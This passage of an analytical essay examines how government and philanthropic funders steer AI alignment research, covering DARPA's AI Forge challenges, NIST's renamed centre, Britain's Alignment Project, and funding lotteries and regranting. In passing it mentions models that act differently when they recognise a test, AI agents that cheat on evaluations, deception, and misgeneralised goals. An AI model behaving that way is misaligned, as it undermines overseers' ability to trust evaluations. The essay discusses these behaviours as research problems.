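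Work on restricting AI could also grow while losing influence. If the new donors gave $2 billion a year to AI safety and only 5 per cent of it went to restrictions, that work would receive $100 million, more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to give in total in 2026. But the other $1.9 billion would pay for most of the jobs, training courses and conferences through which newcomers learn which questions the field takes seriously.

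## Alignment research paid for by governments and defence agencies

Governments also fund alignment research, and unlike private donors, they have armed forces to equip. The US Navy funded research on how sound travels through the sea because it needed to find submarines, and ARPA came to prefer speech programs that it could score. By analogy, a defence agency that funds alignment research would probably favour tests tied to particular missions and systems that obey their operators and keep working under attack. It would probably take less interest in whose intentions an AI system ought to serve, because the chain of command already settles that question for armed forces.

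AI Forge is the best test of this prediction so far. DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched the research programme on 1 June 2026, in partnership with the AI centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency.

### How AI Forge chose its problems

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on DARPA to lead research in interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness, which is a system's ability to keep working properly while someone is trying to make it fail. In January 2026 DARPA brought together eight leading American AI companies, which it doesn't name, and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. According to DARPA's *AI Forge*, the programme's guide for universities, they agreed on the most important problems. The guide lists 15 of these "challenges", five in each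 area.

DARPA mentions no academics in its account of the workshop, although universities will do the research. In its early years, ARPA trusted its laboratories far more.

DARPA justifies the programme by arguing that companies neglect these problems because they "lack immediate commercial payoff". This is doubtful for some of the problems, since a company that sells AI agents already has good reason to stop strangers from manipulating them. DARPA also hopes to influence research it doesn't pay for, writing that a focus on security and reliability "helps steer the broader AI community" towards abilities that national security requires. It plans to make each line of research less risky until companies are willing to invest in it themselves.

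On the programme's web page, DARPA tells companies that taking part will increase their "national security credibility" and let them help shape the "verification infrastructure" for future AI systems. Companies that sell AI to the government may therefore help design the checks their products will have to pass. Their engineers know a lot about how models fail, so excluding them would have been a mistake. But the companies have little reason to suggest research that might show a product shouldn't be sold to the military at all.

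### Small grants and short projects

In DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information from universities, the agency expected to fund several projects a year, each lasting up to a year and costing from $750,000 to $3 million or more. The first-round limit was $1.5 million, including salaries and overheads. The programme provides computing power on top of that, through cloud services.

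According to *About AI Forge*, a page by GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's website, each university may enter one proposal per round, on one challenge. A governing council picks some teams to present their ideas at a "Pitch Day" and then chooses the winners, who demonstrate their results to the same council at the end. GovSignals lists thirteen government sponsors, and all but the NSF and NIST's AI centre are military or intelligence bodies.

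These sums are small for the field. Ten projects at the first round's limit would cost $15 million, less than a tenth of Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution. The programme may have more influence through the people who compete for its money. GovSignals counts 129 participating institutions, and a university allowed only one proposal must first choose among its own researchers. Researchers whose proposals lose, inside the university or at DARPA, will still have tried to answer DARPA's questions.

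The one-year limit also means that AI Forge will mostly attract people who already work close to its challenges. Myers found that scientists rarely move far from their past work even for large grants, and few people can learn a new subject and produce a demonstration in twelve months. A year is long enough to build a monitoring tool or a new test, but very short for alignment theory.

The programme's planned openness is an important improvement on the Navy's surveys of the sea floor, which outsiders could not see. DARPA treats the work as unclassified fundamental research and wants the results released under open-source licences, so that anyone can build on them. But only US citizens and permanent residents may lead a project, and other foreign researchers need approval to take part in the pitches. It is too early to say how open the programme will be in practice, since GovSignals' page lists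 no active projects or published results.

DARPA plans to issue a new call, with revised challenges, about every six months. The second agenda, set out in GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, has nine challenges instead of 15. It adds a fourth area, AI assurance, which covers how to justify continued trust in a system as conditions change. Frequent revision makes sense when AI is improving quickly, but the agenda can change twice during a single project, so a team that needs a second year can't rely on its problem still being on the list.

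### Who would benefit from the research

The table sorts the 15 original challenges by who would gain most if researchers solved them. The sorting is rough, because hospitals and banks also have to protect their AI systems from attack.

| Who would gain most | Aims of the challenges |
|---|---|
| Almost anyone who builds, uses or is affected by AI (7) | Find what causes a model's behaviour; generate reliable explanations automatically; trace why an agent acted as it did; check scientific results produced by AI; build models that people can steer; confine agents to permitted actions; design tests that predict behaviour in real use |
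| Buyers and auditors who can't see inside a model (2) | Find the causes of failures that develop over many steps; keep a record of where each part of a system came from |
| Organisations whose systems face attack or have to act quickly (6) | Correct an agent while it is working; tolerate compromised training data; resist opponents who adapt; keep groups of agents cooperating under attack; protect systems that go on learning; measure robustness credibly |

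Almost half of the challenges would therefore help people far outside the armed forces. The work on failures that develop over many steps is especially useful, because DARPA wants methods that don't require access to a model's internals. The Defense Department needs such methods because it uses models that belong to companies, and independent investigators such as METR need them for the same reason. Here a military need leads researchers to a problem that matters more generally, as it did when the Navy's interest in sonar drew attention to the thermocline.

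The last group fits the prediction. One of its challenges concerns systems that keep learning from new data after they enter service, which gives an enemy a way to corrupt them. The guide states that "the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks" and asks researchers to make it secure. The challenge doesn't fund research into whether the armed forces should use such systems at all.

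The list's omissions also fit this pattern. DARPA defines AI control in terms of "human intent", but when it describes how to judge or correct a system, the standard is usually "operator intent". These can differ. Suppose an official tells an agent to read the private messages of everyone who attended a protest. An agent that does so promptly and stops when told has fully carried out its operator's intent, but not the protesters' and perhaps not the legislature's. No challenge covers what an agent should do if an order is unlawful, or if the people entitled to give it orders disagree. The guide's introduction mentions protecting privacy, but in the challenges this mostly means stopping agents from leaking sensitive data, for example between levels of classification.

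This omission has a reasonable defence. In a democracy, laws and elections decide whose intentions the armed forces serve, and few people would want DARPA's researchers to decide instead. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), a summary of a national security memorandum that the president signed in June, describes a chain of command running from the American people through the president to the people who fight. But soldiers also have a duty to refuse plainly unlawful orders. Whether an AI system could recognise such an order and be relied on to respond well is a technical question, and the answer would be useful even to an army that fully trusts its chain of command.

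### Evidence against the prediction

Several of the challenges come directly from alignment researchers' concerns. DARPA blames many AI failures on goals that developers specified badly. It also lists goals that generalise wrongly, where a model behaves well in training but fails in new situations. For example, if the newest version of a file was always the correct one in training, an agent might learn to pick the newest file and later send someone an unfinished draft.

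The guide also covers systems that behave differently when they recognise a test, as Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 did. DARPA wants tests for deception and for goals that drift over time, and methods to estimate the risk of rare but catastrophic failures. Under the challenge on steerable models, it also wants systems to recognise the limits of their competence and stop to ask for guidance when the stakes are high, rather than obey blindly.

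A simple version of the prediction, that defence money would ignore alignment, is therefore wrong. The armed forces have their own reason to care about alignment, because an agent with the wrong goals is dangerous to the people who deploy it. Ideas from alignment research may also have reached the list through the companies at the workshop, many of which presumably employ alignment researchers, though DARPA's account doesn't show who proposed each item.

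The choice of failures on the list is better explained by whom they harm. The list covers models that deceive or misunderstand their operator, or that obey an intruder, all of which harm the operator. It omits operators who use a reliable model to harm other people. AI companies' research seems to follow a similar pattern, with the customer in the operator's place.

The wording of the second agenda is closer to the military's needs. Each of its four areas has a guiding question, and three of these questions mention missions. The one for AI control is how to "maintain effective authority over agents" as the mission's objectives change. Yet the agenda also includes two problems that would matter just as much to a civilian funder. It adds the control of AI systems that carry out research and development by themselves, which many alignment researchers consider one of the most urgent problems,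 and it keeps the problem of checking scientific work done by systems that know more than any human expert.

### What DARPA means by "AI control"

Alignment researchers usually reserve "AI control" for measures that keep a system safe even if it is not aligned. DARPA uses the phrase for "techniques for building AI systems that reliably execute human intent", which is close to a definition of alignment.

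DARPA's five control challenges cover much more than researchers usually mean by "control". Secure confinement fits the researchers' meaning well, because DARPA assumes that the agent may not be trustworthy. Correcting an agent while it works mostly fits too. Building models that people can steer is alignment research by any ordinary definition. The remaining two challenges concern where a system's parts come from and how to test its performance on a mission, and both would also apply to software that had no goals.

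Because the definition of "AI control" is so broad, totals for spending on it can mislead. Redwood Research's grant from Coefficient Giving and an AI Forge project on the origins of software would both count, though they have little in common. The broad definition also makes it easy for alignment researchers to apply, since they can describe their existing work as control and perhaps change very little else, much as oceanographers presented their projects as relevant to the Navy. That would weaken DARPA's influence on their research. But a team that has promised "operator intent" in its proposal will have to demonstrate it a year later to a council that expects it.

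### Government institutes and the word "safety"

Civilian agencies have motives too, and these can change after an election. In March 2025 Will Knight reported in *Wired* that NIST had sent new instructions to the scientists who worked with its AI Safety Institute. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of these partners, and asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". A partner who studied discrimination by AI systems could read this as advice to change subject, or at least to describe the work differently.

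The institute's own name changed soon afterwards. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported in May that the administration planned to keep the word "safety", and that an early draft of the announcement left the institute with largely the same responsibilities. But the name announced in June, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), left out "safety". NIST (2025) described CAISI as industry's main point of contact within the government for testing commercial AI systems. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

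The centre's names are poor evidence of what its scientists do. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the 2025 change as a continuation of the institute's core mission. The centre still tests advanced models, and its research blog has covered AI agents that cheat on evaluations, which is an alignment problem even if the centre doesn't call it one.

CAISSI's official duties give more evidence of its motives. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre focuses on "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. This favours dangers that testers can show in today's models over those that may appear only in more capable ones. The centre also assesses rival countries' AI systems and looks for hidden malicious behaviour in them. It is also meant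 to oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. That gives it a possible conflict of interest, because a finding that American models are dangerous could become an argument for such regulation. Nothing so far shows that this has affected a result.

The centre has also moved closer to political decisions. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department, which the centre is part of. The move might give test results more weight, since the centre has a role in the government's framework for testing the most advanced models before release. It might also make unwelcome results harder to publish.

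### Britain's Alignment Project

Britain similarly renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks and weapons, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. The new name alone might have led people to expect its research to become more like AI Forge.

Yet in July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers. Its call for proposals covered interpretability and AI control, but also fields much further from any product or weapon. These included complexity theory, which studies how hard problems are for computers to solve, and game theory, which studies how people or machines with different aims interact. The call also listed cryptography, learning theory and cognitive science. Such work might produce a proof about whether a weak judge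 can supervise a stronger AI system, though the proof would not work well as a demonstration for a governing council.

This probably had more to do with who was in charge than with the institute's name. Its chief scientist at the time was Geoffrey Irving, who now leads Resolution and has the same interest in theory. Such a programme was compatible with the British state's motives, but someone with Irving's taste had to propose it, just as the Rockefeller Foundation's funding of molecular biology depended on Weaver.

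Manifund puts the fund at more than £27 million. Besides the British government, its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud computing business, along with philanthropies such as Schmidt Sciences and Halcyon Futures. Because the money is pooled, a researcher can receive a company's support without asking that company for a grant. Pooling also combines funders with different motives, so a project that appeals to only one of them is less likely to dominate the agenda.

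OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it was giving $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the total. Companies therefore supply at least that much of the money, which gives the institute some reason to consider which topics might drive them away. Outsiders could judge how strong that reason is if the government published every backer's share.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The clearest conflict between a defence agency and an AI developer has been about products, not research grants. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but they later disagreed about how the military could use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance within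 the United States. The Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes.

When negotiations failed, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The label restricts the use of Claude by the military and by contractors in their Pentagon work. The government relied on two legal designations, and Anthropic challenged both. In August 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco found one of them unlawful. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, and the majority found "ample support" for it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the judges accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

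The memorandum of June 2026 turns a similar view into general policy. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can, without prior approval, "disable, degrade, or modify" an AI system that American forces depend on. Breaking Defense reported that it also orders agencies to end contracts with any company that tries to restrict how the government uses its AI. But the clause quoted in Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement* is narrower. It applies to companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the policy, and only as far as the law permits.

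The military has a strong case when it objects to suppliers controlling how their products are used. No commander wants equipment that its manufacturer can switch off during a battle, and a supplier's private judgement is an odd way to settle a country's policy on weapons. Some alignment researchers might also hesitate to train a model to refuse orders on principle, since a model that overrules its operator for good reasons could later do so for bad ones.

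Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon suggests how a defence funder may regard limits built into a model. Anthropic wanted its limits in a contract, but a company can also train a model to refuse certain tasks. A model that refused to help with mass surveillance would be working as its developer intended, but it would fail a test of "adherence to operator intent", the standard in AI Forge's guide. Researchers who want to make such refusals reliable can expect little help from a funder that counts them as faults, though this is an inference from how the Pentagon buys AI, not from any proposal that DARPA has turned down.

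The rule on modifying systems could also affect safety work directly. If a company discovered that a model already on military networks was deceiving its users, the company would need approval before changing it. Waiting a few hours for approval would do little harm, but a delay of several weeks could be serious.

The government has not applied its view consistently. Breaking Defense reported that the memorandum allows a waiver for Claude Mythos, an advanced Anthropic model that the National Security Agency was using. An agency will apparently tolerate a supplier it distrusts if it wants the product enough, but university teams competing for a one-year grant have much less to bargain with.

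## Ways to weaken a funder's hold, and how well they work

A university team has more bargaining power if it can take its idea to a second funder. Scientists and donors have also tried funding people instead of projects, awarding grants by lottery, sharing funding decisions among more people, and keeping money away from anyone with a stake in the result. Each of these methods prevents only some kinds of influence.

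### Several funders

A researcher with several funders can continue a line of work even if one of them refuses or withdraws. The Office of Naval Research and the National Science Foundation both funded Louis Herman's studies of how dolphins understand sentences, whereas nobody replaced John Lilly's patrons when they left.

The benefit depends on funders judging differently. Suppose an unusual project has a one-in-five chance of appealing to any given funder. If five funders judge it independently, the chance that at least one says yes is:

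1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵ ≈ 0.67

If the five funders take advice from the same people and share one account of how AI might cause a disaster, they will usually give the same answer. A researcher who writes all five applications then has a chance of funding close to 0.2, little better than from writing one.

Funders of alignment research share advisers as well as donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) names nine evaluators, two of whom (Nate Soares and Zvi Mowshowitz) are also among the fifteen at Lightcone Commons. According to Manifund, the head of the Transformative AI Fund also evaluates grants for Lightcone Commons, and the founder of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund sits on an advisory board at Schmidt Sciences. Because of this overlap, counting funders overstates the number of separate opinions. The overlap is not improper,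 since few people know the field well enough to judge its proposals.

Small funds can also disappear. The Long-Term Future Fund used to make 100 to 200 grants a year, many of them to individuals. Its public database lists 20 for 2025, and it closed in August 2026. It is spending most of its remaining money through the first round of Lightcone Commons, where several of its managers plan to keep making grants.

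Independent judgment also has a drawback, because it gives bad projects more chances to get funded too. If four funders refuse to pay for work they think would make AI more dangerous, the fifth may still pay for it.

### Grants to people

A funder gives up much of its control over research questions when it pays a scientist for several years without approving each project. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity, does this for biomedical researchers. In the 1990s it appointed them for five years at a time, let them change direction, and was lenient at the first review if their early work had failed. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) mostly pays for defined projects, and scientists have to show results when they apply for renewal.

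*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared 73 scientists whom the institute appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. It gave more weight to the prizewinners whose earlier records most resembled the appointees', then looked at how each group's output changed after the appointments.

The appointment raised a scientist's number of papers by an estimated 39 per cent, and the number among the most-cited 1 per cent by 96 per cent. Appointees also produced 35 per cent more "flops," meaning papers cited less than any they had written before. We would expect people who take more risks to have more hits and more flops. If the institute had merely picked scientists who were already likely to succeed, the flops should not have increased. The subjects of appointees' papers also became more novel.

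The comparison can't separate the effect of freedom from the appointment's other benefits. Institute investigators also had more money, and a famous appointment attracts good students. The scientists in both groups were already exceptional, so the results may not apply to an average researcher or to someone just out of a training programme.

A funder that pays people instead of funding projects still chooses the people, and Warren Weaver had his greatest influence on biology through such choices. The GTR AI Safety Fund, which the German investor Jan Beckers launched in September 2026 with €50 million over three to seven years, backs individuals and young organisations instead of setting projects, but it still lists the dangers it wants them to work on. Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind, launched the same month, also looks for founders, but it publishes a list of the organisations it wants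 them to start. A founder who takes up an item on that list has less freedom than a Howard Hughes investigator, even though both schemes can be described as investing in people.

### Drawing lots

A lottery takes away a funder's power to choose among the proposals in the draw. Avin's *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* uses a computer simulation to test whether this would help a field learn more.

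The simulation represents a research topic as a square grid. Each cell is a possible project, neighbouring cells are similar projects, and the height of a cell is the importance of what the project would discover. The program scatters hills over the grid at random and places scientists on it, with one scientist for every 200 cells. It then repeats these steps for fifty simulated years:

1. Each scientist works on one cell until the grant ends, after two to seven years.
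2. The scientist's discovery adds the height of that cell to the field's total, and the cell drops to zero because nobody can discover the same thing twice.
3. The scientist proposes to move to the highest neighbouring cell and joins a pool with newcomers, who appear at random places.
4. The funder chooses from the pool, and those it rejects leave the field.

In the fuller version, an important discovery also lowers the hills around it, because similar work is no longer new, and raises a new hill elsewhere.

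The funder's methods differ in step 4. In the method that represents peer review, the funder picks the highest projects it can see, and it can see only cells within two steps of funded work. In the lottery, it picks at random. Avin also tried a mixed method called triage, which spends half the money on the highest visible projects and distributes the other half by lottery among projects the funder can't see.

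On large grids (100 by 100 cells or more), the lottery and triage found considerably more than peer review did. Peer review kept funding work near old successes, where less and less remained to discover, and left newcomers in unexplored areas unfunded. In the fuller version of the model, even an imaginary funder that could see the whole grid did about as well as the lottery on large grids. Avin relates the funder's limited view to an experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, in which reviewers' scores fell sharply once more than 70 per cent of a proposal's key terms were new to the literature.

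Several assumptions favour the lottery. In the model, all scientists are equally able, none improves with experience, and every project succeeds. Newcomers also arrive all over the grid, whereas supervisors and the funder's call for proposals influence where real applicants start. If real applicants all crowd onto the hill the funder likes, a lottery among them will explore very little. Avin warns against basing policy on the model alone.

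### What real lotteries have changed

Real funders use partial lotteries, in which reviewers remove the weaker proposals before the draw. The Austrian Science Fund's 1000 Ideas programme gives €50,000 to €175,000 for up to two years of risky research, and it hides applicants' names from the reviewers. *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program* (Vingre, Machado and colleagues, 2026) found that under the lottery, an applicant's past citations mattered less to success, and signs of novelty in their earlier work mattered more. Although a random draw can't favour novel work, it can stop reviewers from marking such work down in a final ranking. Hiding applicants' names may also explain part of the difference.

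After winning funding, researchers published more unusual combinations of fields than unfunded applicants did. About a fifth said their original approach had failed. In a later article, *Funding high-risk research*, Vingre put the share at about a quarter and added that most winners had little trouble publishing even when their hypotheses turned out wrong. The Austrian fund commissioned the evaluation of its own programme, which is a reason for some caution about the favourable verdict.

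Scientists are more likely to accept such lotteries when they win. Among funded scientists, 81 per cent thought the draw was acceptable for this programme, compared with 57 per cent of those turned down. About half of each group thought it raised the risk of choosing poor projects.

In Britain, the lottery may mainly have changed who applied. The British Academy began drawing lots for small grants in the humanities and social sciences in 2022, and applications rose from about 600 to over 1,100 a round. According to its *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), the share of awards going to researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 11 to 17 per cent, but their share of applications rose by the same amount, from 13 to 19 per cent. With more applicants, each also has a smaller chance of an award unless the budget grows.

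A lottery also gives researchers who study steering a random change in funding, which they usually lack. Because chance picks the winners, later differences between winners and losers should come from the money. Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, followed 88 researchers who had entered a lottery run by New Zealand's Health Research Council. The winners published 5 per cent fewer papers than the losers, but the uncertainty ranged from 33 per cent fewer to 39 per cent more. With so few people, the study couldn't show much about how money affects output. A larger study could measure agenda steering directly by comparing the topics that winners and losers chose.

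An AI safety funder could easily try awarding grants by lottery. The grant scheme grantmaking.ai received 581 applications in 2026. Its reviewers endorsed 91, but its $1 million reached only 33 projects. Drawing lots among the 91 would have cost nothing extra, though it would have ignored any knowledge the reviewers had of which were best.

A lottery does not remove the steering that happens before the draw. Even if DARPA chose the winners of AI Forge at random, they would all still be working on problems from DARPA's list.

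### Sharing out the decisions

In regranting, a donor gives other people budgets and lets them make grants as they see fit. Manifund runs such a scheme alongside ordinary donations, and its platform moved about $7 million to about 167 projects in the first ten months of 2026, an average of roughly $42,000 each. A regrantor can decide within days and can back someone a large foundation's staff would never have time to meet. The donor still chooses the regrantors, and one person deciding alone may favour friends or miss a mistake a colleague would have caught.

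Manifund also publishes the proposals it receives, including those that get no funding. Rejected proposals are some of the best evidence of how funders steer research agendas, but most funders keep theirs private.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund combines several people's judgments instead. In its "S-Process," each evaluator states how valuable the next dollar would be to each applicant, given what the applicant has already received. The first $100,000 might pay a researcher's salary and be very valuable, while the fifth might be worth very little. The fund then runs an algorithm that assigns a little money on each evaluator's behalf in turn. The evaluators discuss the results and revise their figures, and the donors decide whose recommendations to fund.

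Letting evaluators take turns allocating money protects unusual opinions better than averaging their scores does. Suppose six evaluators each direct $1 million, and one thinks an odd theory project is the best in the round while the other five think it worthless. A funder that ranked projects by average score would reject it. Under the S-Process, the evaluator who favors it can fund it without persuading the others.

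The donors can still favour one evaluator over another. In 2026 the fund expected its Freedom Track to distribute $2 million to $4 million, but the final recommendations gave it $31.2 million, more than twice the Main Track's $13.5 million. Another $10.4 million came from a "Synthetic Mean Recommender." Judging by its name, this averages the evaluators' views, which loses some of the advantage of having them take turns.

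The process was also slow. The recommendations appeared on 30 September 2026, 161 days after applications closed on 22 April. An evaluator from one of the fund's annual rounds complained in *SFF is very suboptimal* that the experience was bad for both applicants and evaluators, but thought the decisions themselves were "moderately good," probably with over half the value that a better system could have got from the same budget.

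Confusion over who had the final say made the 2026 round worse. The company that runs the process asked a panel of outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants. Early messages to evaluators described the panel as able to approve or veto grants, but it could only advise. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* attributes the mistake to confusion inside the company about the panel's role. Ethan Ashkie, the company's chief executive, admitted that the process had caused delays and "backlash from some Evaluators". The company itself decided which of the disputed grants to help arrange, so a process designed to spread decisions still ended with a central gatekeeper. Some check of this kind is hard to avoid, because without one a single enthusiastic evaluator can get money for a harmful project.

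The fund uses Speculation Grants to make faster decisions. Around 40 people each have a budget of $400,000 to $500,000 and can approve grants from it at any time. If each had a one-in-twenty chance of liking a project, and all of them read it and judged independently, there would be an 87 per cent chance that at least one would like it. These 40 people are also gatekeepers, because over 95 per cent of the applications that the fund evaluated in past rounds had already won a Speculation Grant. An applicant needs only one supporter among them, but has little chance of reaching the main evaluators without one.

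Lightcone Commons uses a similar process and tries to make it quicker. It invites some people to make immediate grants on their own authority, and the next round repays them from the first money it assigns to those projects. It hopes to run a round every month. The first round closed to applicants on 23 August 2026, with recommendations expected around 23 October. By 1 November Lightcone Commons had published no results, although at least one applicant had announced a grant. It charges fees of up to 5 per cent, of which 2 percentage points go to the evaluators. It expects to distribute $45 million in the first round, so total fees could reach $2.25 million.

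### Keeping money away from interests

Some rules are meant to remove a funder's reason to want a particular answer. On 22 October 2026, Coefficient Giving said that, by default, it and Good Ventures would keep no shares in the for-profit AI and biosecurity companies they invest in. They give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. Coefficient Giving also funds work on AI policy, and if it kept the shares, a policy that hurt one of these companies would reduce the value of its holdings. The foundation says Coefficient Giving expects the investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

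This removes most of the financial conflict at a modest cost, since the money still goes to a cause that Coefficient Giving supports. A little of the conflict remains, because a higher share price would still pay for more mosquito nets. The staff will also probably want the companies they picked to succeed, whoever owns the shares.

The Astralis Foundation takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, or from governments or political parties active in AI policy. It has more than a dozen donors and says that none of them dominates. The foundation is considering funding scrutiny of AI companies, and its donor policy lets it do so without worrying that a donor's employer will object. The policy may also help it work with think tanks that don't want to appear influenced by the industry.

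Astralis could forgo a lot of money for this independence. It has ruled out donations from people who still work at Anthropic, whose founders and staff may soon be the largest new source of money for alignment research. As Manifund describes it, the rule also doesn't cover donors who own shares in AI companies without working at them.

Neither policy changes what funders believe. A foundation with no shares and no industry donors can still think the main danger is a model escaping human control, and so neglect the danger of a government using an obedient one. Its staff may have learned that view in the same training programmes as the companies' researchers.

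Putting an independent body between the funder and the scientists leaves a similar gap. Weilgart and colleagues proposed one for the US Navy's whale research money, which would have stopped naval officials from choosing the biologists. But as Holman and Bruner's warning suggests, such a body might reward scientists whom the Navy's money had already made productive. To avoid this, it would have to deliberately favour neglected methods, which is itself a form of steering.

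### The case for steering

Some funders should steer research. A government-funded trial in 1989 counted deaths instead of irregular heartbeats, and so revealed that a heart-drug treatment was lethal. Allocating the money by lottery would not have helped anyone. A funder that has correctly identified an urgent problem does harm if it moves money to less important ones for the sake of variety.

Avin's simulation supports part of this argument. Choosing the best visible projects did better relative to the lottery as the funder saw further, but triage still outperformed choosing the best visible projects even when the funder could see four or five steps. Probably no one can see that far in alignment research, because the field is young and has few past successes to judge by. Open Philanthropy's staff also admitted in 2025 that their list of favoured topics leaned towards areas they already knew.

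Independence can also lead researchers away from the problem a funder wants solved. Physics gained when Peter Higgs left gravitation aside at Chapel Hill, but a patron who badly needed an answer about gravity would have been disappointed. The Howard Hughes comparison doesn't show whether researchers stayed on a particular problem, because it counts citations in any subject. An alignment researcher with complete freedom might move to making models more capable, where the jobs are better paid, and score very highly on citations.

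Avin's simulated scientists had fifty years, but if dangerous AI may arrive within a few years, a method that discovers more by the end of the century is of little use. Coefficient Giving's twelve-day decision on Jacob Tsimerman's institute then looks much better than a five-month process. But regrantors and the holders of Speculation Grants can be just as quick, since each decides alone. Most of the delay comes from combining judgments, so a funder in a hurry can still let several people decide separately if it accepts more mistakes.

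If the largest funder is wrong about which problem matters, a short deadline may also leave the field too little time to train people for the right one. Triage is a hedge against this, and it needn't take half the budget, which is the only share Avin tested in the simulation. Two per cent of the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to give in 2026 would be $20 million, as much as all the Speculation Grant budgets combined.
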